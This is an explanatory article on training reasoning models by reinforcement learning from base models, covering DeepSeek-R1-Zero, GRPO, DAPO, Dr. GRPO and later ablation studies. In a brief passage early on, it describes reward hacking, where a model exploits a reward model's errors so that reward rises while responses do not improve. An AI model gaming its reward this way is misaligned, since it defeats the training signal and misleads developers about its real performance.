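# Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-up: the open reproductions after DeepSeek-R1

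## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed and what others had to reproduce

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought and often very long, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, but OpenAI published little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a paper on how it had made them. R1 was the finished product, while R1-Zero was closer to an experiment. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model straight from pretraining, showed it no worked examples of reasoning, and trained it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose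 from 15.6% to more than 70%, and its responses grew to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Developers had usually trained models on demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. R1-Zero suggested that the demonstrations were optional, at least for mathematics and code. But DeepSeek published the trained weights without the training code or the full data, and its first paper left out most of the settings. Other researchers had to run the training again to find out whether the result applied to language models in general or only to DeepSeek's very large model.

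### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with more exam questions, since web pages contain both.

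Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller, chosen set of prompts paired with responses worth imitating. When those responses contain worked reasoning and reinforcement learning follows, the stage is called a cold start. The name is confusing because the stage is in effect a warm-up for the reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses instead of giving it text to imitate. The model samples a complete response, called a rollout, and a reward function scores it. The model's parameters are then updated to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable. A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running submitted code against tests. The main alternative is a reward model, a second network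 that predicts how good a response is. A reward model misjudges some responses, and with long training the model being trained tends to exploit those errors. This is called reward hacking, and it makes the reward rise while the responses get no better.

Most of the methods in this area are policy-gradient methods. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over responses $o$ to a question $q$, with parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form the update follows

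$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

where $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the response did than the expected result. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the response more likely; the advantage decides whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how far. Subtracting an expected result matters because a raw reward carries little information by itself. If the model already solves a question every time, one more correct answer is no reason to change anything.

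Zero RL is reinforcement learning that starts from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The update formula only reweights responses that the model sampled, so if the base model never samples a correct answer to a question, there is no correct answer to reinforce. The experiment therefore needed a base model that could already answer some questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3-Base started from a baseline of 15.6%.

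### PPO and GRPO

Sampling long responses is expensive, and developers would like to take several update steps from one batch. After the first step, though, the model is no longer quite the model that produced the batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, handles this with the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

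$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t \mid c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the text before token $o_t$, which consists of the question $q$ and the earlier tokens of the response, $o_{<t}$. PPO then maximises a clipped objective:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, consider a token that had probability 0.50 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.60 and is flat after that, so the gradient vanishes. If the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.40 and is flat below that. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets its full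 gradient.

PPO usually gets its advantages from a value model (or critic), a second network that predicts the expected final reward from a partial response. Generalized advantage estimation combines these predictions with the reward, and a parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions get. With $\lambda = 1$, no discounting of later rewards, and a reward only at the end, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point.

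DeepSeek had two complaints about value models. A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes additional memory and computation. Its predictions from the first half of a long chain of thought also mean little, because the response may later revise or contradict its beginning. The supplement to DeepSeek's peer-reviewed article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes a small comparison on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's preferred method at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open implementations, but came close at $\lambda = 1$. This shows that a badly chosen setting can make PPO look bad, which is weaker than a case against PPO itself. It also shows that DeepSeek judged the tuning and the extra network not worthwhile.

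The preferred method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and uses the group itself as the standard of comparison. If the responses receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

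If the model answers a question 16 times and gets 4 right, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one of the 16 were correct, its advantage would be about $+3.87$, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all 16 were correct, or all wrong, every numerator would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round. Every token in a response shares the response's advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a solution that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as the step that corrected it.

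These advantages go into a clipped objective like PPO's, with one more term:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

The last term is a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract this penalty from the reward at each token. DeepSeek objects that these per-token penalties add up over a response, which may discourage long ones. In DeepSeek's printed formula, $\rho_i$ is the ratio for a whole response, which leaves open how to average the loss over tokens. Several of the later projects changed this averaging.

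### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. The short prompt template described a conversation in which an assistant first reasons about a question and then answers it, and it required the reasoning and the answer to be in separate pairs of tags. DeepSeek left out any guidance on how to reason, such as an instruction to double-check, because it wanted to see what training would produce without it.

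The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as a box. For programming problems, DeepSeek compiled the model's code and ran it on test cases. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside its tags. DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training and did not want to keep retraining the reward model to prevent it.

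The revised version of DeepSeek-AI's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings for the R1-Zero run. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled responses per question, for a total of 512 responses. The learning rate was 3e-6 and the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the KL penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself but let it move far from the base model over the whole run. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards, and both accuracy and response length jumped when the limit doubled.

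On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, accuracy at levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy at level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also found that the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's output rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version of the model stops in the middle of an algebra problem, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again. The word counts are better evidence than this anecdote, but a count of "wait" shows only that the model writes the word more often. It doesn't show whether the re-examination that follows helps, or whether the base model already wrote this way.

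### What R1 added

R1-Zero's outputs were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. A cold start: supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long worked examples.
2. Reinforcement learning much as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
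3. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek got by sampling from the stage 2 model and keeping correct responses. The rest covered writing, factual questions and the like.
4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general requests, for which reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

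According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek built R1's cold-start examples largely from R1-Zero's reasoning. It sampled many responses from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. R1's pipeline therefore depended on an earlier zero-RL run.

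DeepSeek's reasons for the cold start also changed between versions. In January 2025, it wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of training, and it reported better performance from a carefully designed pattern of examples. In the supplement, DeepSeek calls the motive mainly "product-driven" because users like reasoning in the first person and in one language.

### Two figures for the same model

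The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports AIME 2024 scores of 71.0% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. The revised version raises R1-Zero's score to 77.9% and leaves R1's unchanged, and Nature Asia's press release for the journal article repeats the revised figures. Both versions report 86.7% for R1-Zero under majority voting, where the most common answer among many samples counts as the model's answer. The single-answer scores, which DeepSeek calls pass@1, are averages over 64 sampled responses per question (avg@64).

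The revision shrinks the apparent disadvantage of skipping the warm-up. R1 leads R1-Zero by 8.8 points on the first pair of figures and by 1.9 on the second. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the later gap is smaller than one problem. The longer response limit late in training may explain the change, though that is a guess. Reproductions from the spring of 2025 compared their results with 71.0, the figure before the revision.

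Neither gap isolates the effect of the cold start, because R1 also had 800,000 further examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's scores for R1's intermediate checkpoints are more direct evidence of its effect. The extra stages did not help on every benchmark. In the revised paper, R1-Zero scores 88.1 on China's 2024 secondary-school mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8 for the finished R1, but its Codeforces rating for competitive programming is much lower, at 1,444 compared with 2,029.

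### What was missing

In early 2025, a group that wanted to repeat the run had the weights, the GRPO formula, the prompt template and a description of the rewards. The first version of the paper gave no learning rate, KL coefficient, batch size or clipping range, and it did not say how many questions DeepSeek had trained on or where they came from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside study of the models published in April 2025, says only that the data came from "unknown sources".

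Most of these numbers were first published in the peer-reviewed version in September 2025, after the first wave of reproductions had finished. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping range $\varepsilon$ to 10, while a reader of the earlier paper would probably have assumed 0.2. At 10, the lower limit on the probability ratio is negative, so it has no effect, and a token's probability can grow elevenfold before it is clipped. DeepSeek warned that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risk instability.

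The later disclosure is also incomplete. The supplement lists about 80,000 prompts, with 26,000 for mathematics, 17,000 for code, 22,000 for science and 15,000 for logic. But DeepSeek equates 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions and is not obviously consistent with the supplement's total. DeepSeek lists the weights, code for running the models and a sample of data as released, but no training code.

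Scale was another obstacle. Training R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors about 198 hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of R1 as a whole at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. Few outside groups could train a 671-billion-parameter model, so most worked with far smaller ones. DeepSeek's results at that smaller scale were discouraging. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, which became the score for open projects to beat. Distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on R1's responses, reached 72.6%.

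DeepSeek later disclosed that its first attempts, on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model, had failed to produce meaningful gains on AIME, and it advised others to use large models. By then, others had already tried small ones. TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and colleagues, appeared within days of R1 and trained small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. It showed that something like the R1-Zero effect could appear cheaply on a narrow task, though one easier than competition mathematics.

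### What counts as starting from a base model

"No worked examples" describes the stages of training, not everything the model has seen. DeepSeek says that it deliberately put no synthetic data into the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen a significant amount of reasoning text. Some developers go further and mix instruction-style data (questions followed by helpful answers) into pretraining; Alibaba's Qwen team described doing so for Qwen2. Such a model is still a base model in that it has had no separate tuning stage, but it may behave much like one that has. This matters here because, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out, the early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used the Qwen2.5 family.

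To address the worry that the method only works on models that have absorbed o1-style text, DeepSeek tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1 and therefore before text from reasoning models could have spread on the web. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is evidence against the worry, but it doesn't show how much ordinary worked mathematics the base model needs.

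Some work fits the description only loosely. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral AI, describes reinforcement learning on Mistral Medium 3, a checkpoint already tuned to follow instructions but not for long reasoning. That run skipped the reasoning warm-up but did not start from a base model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from a base model with a trillion parameters. Partway through, they returned to the base model, fine-tuned it on shortened responses from their first stage, and then resumed reinforcement learning.

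The remaining large projects began from plain base models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B, the same model as DeepSeek's smaller run, and trained it with PPO. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained that model with a modified version of GRPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied one procedure to several model families.

| Project | Organisation | Date | Starting checkpoint | Algorithm | Released |
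|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek | January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | GRPO | Weights, inference code, data sample |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | StepFun, Tsinghua University | March 2025 | Qwen2.5 base models up to 32B | PPO without a KL penalty | Code, settings, data, weights |
| DAPO, by Yu and colleagues | ByteDance, Tsinghua University | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B base | Modified GRPO | Training code and data with the paper |
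| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | March 2025 | Ten base models, 0.5B to 32B | GRPO | Code, weights, analysis tools |
| *Magistral* | Mistral AI | June 2025 | Mistral Medium 3, instruction-tuned | Modified GRPO | Weights of a smaller model, Magistral Small |
| Ring-Zero, by Tang and colleagues | Renmin University of China, Ant Group | July 2026 | Base model with 1 trillion parameters | Clipped importance-sampling policy gradient with GRPO-style advantages | Training details in the paper |

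## DAPO: four changes that made GRPO work on a 32B base model

DAPO began as an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's smaller-scale run. Yu and colleagues ran plain GRPO on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and got 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out details needed to make training work. In the team's own runs, the model's samples lost their variety too early, the reward was noisy and training was unstable. The team developed Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO) to address these problems, which raised the score to 50%.

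In each round of training, the model answered 512 mathematics questions 16 times each, and the team made 16 gradient updates on the 8,192 responses before sampling again. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned −1. The AIME figures are averages over 32 samples per question (avg@32).

### Entropy collapse and the raised clip

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

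$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. For a choice between two tokens at 0.5 each, $H$ is 0.69; at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. Some fall in entropy is healthy, since a model that has learned something should be more certain. In the first PPO and GRPO runs, though, entropy fell fast and early, and for some questions the 16 responses were almost identical. A model in that state has stopped coming across better solutions, and GRPO has little left to compare. This is entropy collapse.

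Yu and colleagues trace part of it to the upper clipping limit. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that limit is 1.2 times the token's probability at sampling. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. For a token at 0.01, which might open a different approach to the problem, the limit is only 0.012. The tokens that hit the upper limit in the team's runs had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this account.

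DAPO therefore sets the two limits separately:

$$\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\; 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\; 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

The token at 0.01 can now reach 0.0128. All 16 updates compute the ratio relative to the model that sampled the batch, so the limit applies once per batch. If the token reached its ceiling in every batch, it would need about 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and about 16 under the new one. Under the limit of 10 that DeepSeek later disclosed for R1, it would need only two. These counts are idealised because a token at 0.01 won't appear in a successful response in every batch, and because clipping only removes a token's own gradient, so updates to other tokens can still raise its probability past the ceiling.

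The team did not change the lower limit. A larger $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ would let one batch push a rare token's probability close to zero, and the model would then almost never sample it again.

### Dynamic sampling

A question whose 16 responses are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to the GRPO update, and questions with only right answers become common as the model improves. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 responses will be correct in about 44% of rounds, and at 99% this rises to 85%. If such questions take up 40% of a 512-question batch, only about 307 questions contribute to the update, and the averaged gradient gets smaller and noisier.

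DAPO throws these questions out and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. Formally, it adds a condition to the objective:

$$0 < \left|\{\,o_i : o_i \text{ is correct}\,\}\right| < G$$

In the example above, filling the batch would take about 853 questions instead of 512. The extra sampling adds less time than this suggests, because a system that waits for every response before updating spends most of its time on the few longest ones. Yu and colleagues report that the filtered run reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. But counting only updates slightly favors DAPO, since it leaves out the discarded responses. Like GRPO, DAPO still learns nothing from questions the model never solves.

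### Token-level loss

Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for the clipped term that token $t$ of response $i$ contributes to the objective, $n_i$ for the number of tokens in response $i$, and $N$ for the number of tokens in the whole group. GRPO, as most people implement it, averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses (sample-level loss). DAPO averages over all tokens in the group at once (token-level loss):

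$$J_{\text{sample}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,n_i} \qquad\qquad J_{\text{token}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{N}$$

In a group of two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the sample-level loss gives each token of the short response a weight of $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{100} = 0.005$ and each token of the long one a weight of 0.0005. The token-level loss gives every token a weight of $1/1{,}100 \approx 0.0009$.

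Because of the tenfold difference, the model learns less per token from a good long solution and is corrected only weakly for a bad one. The team found that very long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words. With the sample-level loss, entropy and response length both grew in a way the team considered unhealthy. The token-level loss stopped this, though it makes the long response in the example account for 91% of the update.

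### Responses that run out of room

Training needs a maximum response length, and a response that reaches it is cut off before the final answer. By default, that response is scored as wrong, even though its reasoning may have been sound. This penalty for length is the reward noise the team identified.

The first remedy was overlong filtering, which masks the loss from truncated responses so that they neither raise nor lower any probability. That steadied training and improved accuracy. The second was a penalty that grows with length, added to the reward for correctness:

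$$R_{\text{length}}(o) = \begin{cases} 0 & |o| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |o| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The penalty grows gradually as a response approaches the 20,480-token cut-off. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and gets −0.5, so its total reward is 0.5 if its answer is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct response that uses all 20,480 tokens gets a total of 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong one.

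### The missing KL term and the integer answers

DAPO also drops GRPO's KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. That restriction suits training on human preferences, where the aim is to adjust a model without changing it much. A model has to change a lot to learn to write long chains of thought, so Yu and colleagues saw no use for the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* adds that the penalty keeps a model near text on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answers. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory that the reference model would take. Later projects disputed whether to remove the penalty entirely.

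The team also built a training dataset, DAPO-Math-17K, from about 17,000 problems collected from the web and from competition sites. They had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer, because a checking program can easily compare two integers but may fail to match two equal expressions that are written differently. For example, one original problem asks for the smallest possible $x$ on a given circle, and the answer is $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten version states that the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19.

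This removes one kind of reward error but can introduce another, because a wrong answer such as $10 - 3\sqrt{6}$ can also give the right sum, 19. The rewritten question also reveals the form of the answer. AIME answers are always integers, so the training format matches the test. DeepSeek trained on different data, so the comparison of 50% with 47% is between two whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

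### What the ablation can and cannot separate

The paper reports how the score rose as the team added its changes one by one. The four changes took five steps because the team added its handling of long responses in two parts.

| Configuration | AIME 2024, avg@32 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + raised upper clip | 38 | 2 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 | 3 |
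| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

Each gain in the last column depends on which changes were already in place, so the column doesn't show that dynamic sampling matters most and the token-level loss least. Overlong filtering and the soft penalty both deal with responses that run too long, so whichever was added first probably reduced the gain measured for the other. Dynamic sampling gained 8 points on top of the other four changes, but the table doesn't show what it would have gained on plain GRPO. The table covers only one of the 120 possible orders. Measuring a change's effect in the finished system requires removing it and keeping the rest. The table allows that only for dynamic sampling, because the second-to-last row is the full algorithm without it. The paper reports no such run for the other four changes, and the table has no row for the KL term.

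The gains of 1 and 2 points could also be due to chance, since each is smaller than the value of a single AIME problem. Averaging over 32 samples reduces the noise from sampling, but not the variation between training runs. Yu and colleagues warn that minor changes in data or settings can grow into large deviations over a run. They keep the token-level loss mainly because it made training steadier, which a final score would not measure.

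In most of the DAPO team's runs, the reward on the training questions rose smoothly but often had little to do with accuracy on held-out problems. The team found it more useful to monitor response length together with held-out accuracy, and to monitor entropy, which rose slowly in their good runs after the higher clipping limit had stopped it from collapsing.

### Dr. GRPO: removing the divisors

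Days after DAPO appeared, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reached a related conclusion by derivation. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward $R$. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\big(R(q,o) - B\big)\right]$$

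Here $B$ is a baseline, which may be any quantity that doesn't depend on the token in question. Subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)\,B = B\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v) = B\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as $B$. That mean includes the response's own reward, but this only shrinks every advantage by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, or 15/16 for a group of 16. So the derivation supports subtracting the mean. GRPO also divides by the length of the response and by the standard deviation of the rewards, and neither division appears in the derivation.

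Dividing by length has opposite effects on right and wrong answers. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token response. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, so the model's wrong answers gradually get longer. Among correct answers, the short ones get stronger reinforcement.

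Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. When 8 of 16 responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division doubles the advantages. When only 1 of 16 is correct, it is about 0.24, and the division multiplies them by 4.1. Dynamic sampling removes questions with 0 or 16 correct responses but keeps those with 1 or 15, where the extra weight is greatest.

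The proposed repair, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), takes out both divisors:

$$J_{\text{Dr}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\tilde{A}_i\right)\right], \qquad \tilde{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

In code, the sum over tokens is divided by a fixed number, such as the maximum response length, so the division doesn't favour any response over another.

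DAPO's fix is only partly the same. It still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and its token-level loss, as written, divides by the number of tokens in the group. This gives tokens equal weight only within a group, so questions that call for long solutions still get less weight per token. For example, a token in a group whose responses total 110,000 tokens has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a group that totals 1,100.

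To test the fix, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, reward and response length rose together in both runs. When the reward levelled off, responses kept getting longer with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, the two models were about equally accurate, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO therefore saved tokens without raising accuracy, whereas DAPO reported a 20-point gain. A run on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same pattern.

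Growing response length was one of R1-Zero's most striking features, but this result is a reason to interpret it cautiously, since a divisor in the loss can cause part of such growth. It is unclear whether that happened in R1-Zero, because DeepSeek's printed formula doesn't settle how DeepSeek averaged over tokens. The team found the same divisor in all five open PPO implementations it examined, though PPO's formula has no such term. One of the five was verl, the framework on which ByteDance built DAPO.

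### Tests of the components on other models

DAPO's evidence comes from one base model and one benchmark. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a study from Alibaba and several universities, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched the individual techniques on and off in a common set-up. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in both base and aligned versions (aligned meaning after Alibaba's own post-training). They trained the models on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They give the results as training curves, which show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

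The token-level loss improved learning speed, peak accuracy and stability on the 8B base model, most clearly on hard problems, but the older sample-level loss was usually better on the aligned 8B model. Because DAPO also trained a base model, these results support its use of the token-level loss, which had added only one point in DAPO's own table.

The raised clip gave the opposite result. On the aligned models it slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. On the base models it barely changed entropy and sometimes made accuracy worse, although DAPO had introduced it for a base model. The number of updates per batch may explain part of this. DAPO took 16, while the batch sizes in this study imply about one, which leaves token probabilities little opportunity to reach either clipping limit. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens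 in the base models. But the aligned models benefited under the same settings, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation.

They also looked at which tokens the limit affects. At 0.2 it mostly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. At 0.28 it affected fewer tokens, mainly common ones such as "is" and "the". That supports DAPO's account of the mechanism, even if the gain in accuracy depends on the model. The best value also varied by model. The aligned 4B model kept improving up to 0.32, the highest value tested, while the aligned 8B model did best at 0.28.

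Overlong filtering helped a good deal with a length limit of about 8,000 tokens, but little with a limit of 20,000. At the higher limit, many of the truncated responses were repeating themselves and would never have stopped, so it was fair to score them as wrong. Yet DAPO gained 6 points from the same filter with a limit of 20,480 tokens. Perhaps a 32B model cut off at that length is more often partway through useful reasoning than an 8B model is, but neither paper tests this.

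Liu and colleagues partly confirm Dr. GRPO's criticism of dividing by the standard deviation. With easy training problems, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it inflated the updates. Leaving out the division made training more stable with these problems but made no real difference with hard ones. They prefer to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This also removes the bias between questions, since every question in the batch then has the same divisor.

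They combined only that change and the token-level loss, and called the result Lite PPO. On both base models it outperformed GRPO and the full DAPO, whose accuracy on the smaller model peaked and then collapsed. So two changes were enough at this scale, and DAPO's other additions may have been unnecessary or harmful. All the models were from the Qwen3 family, and the researchers warn that other families may behave differently.

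### Does dynamic sampling earn its cost?

Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain in DAPO's table, but Liu and colleagues tested it only as part of the full algorithm. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, switched off dynamic sampling alone and got better results. With it on, the training objective was higher, but accuracy stopped improving after about step 75, and each step took over 25% longer.

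This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that was already instruction-tuned, and trained it only on the Countdown number puzzle. Lian also says the filter removes the correct responses to a question and leaves the inferior ones to be compared with each other. DAPO's filter instead removes whole questions and doesn't change the set of responses to the questions it keeps, so either Lian's explanation is mistaken or the implementation differed from DAPO's.

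Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a theoretical objection. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. They prove that filtering multiplies the expected advantage of a correct response by $\alpha^+$ and that of a wrong response by $\alpha^-$, where

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^+} = 1-p^{\,G-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha^-} = 1-(1-p)^{\,G-1}$$

For a hard question with $p = 0.1$ and 16 responses, $\alpha^+$ is almost exactly 1 and $\alpha^-$ is 1.26. With 8 responses, $\alpha^-$ is 1.92. Without the filter, many wrong responses to a hard question belong to groups with no correct response, so their advantage is zero. Removing them raises the average size of the advantage among the wrong responses that remain. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong responses it has seen instead of building on the rare correct ones.

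The theorem holds, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group because each is measured from the group's mean. The filter only removes groups in which every advantage is zero, so in the remaining groups the total push towards correct responses still equals the total push away from wrong ones. The average penalty per wrong response goes up because the same total is spread over fewer wrong responses.

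Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They trained Qwen3 base models on DAPO's own dataset for 200 steps, limited responses to about 4,000 tokens, and averaged scores across seven mathematics benchmarks. DAPO scored 34.6 to GRPO's 33.7 on the 4B model and 41.5 to 37.7 on the 8B model. The advantage on the 8B model is real but far smaller than the 20 points on Qwen2.5-32B, and the short limit leaves little room for the long responses that several of DAPO's changes address. Gan and colleagues credit dynamic sampling with the largest share of DAPO's improvement, but they base this on the last row of the cumulative table and did not run DAPO without dynamic sampling.

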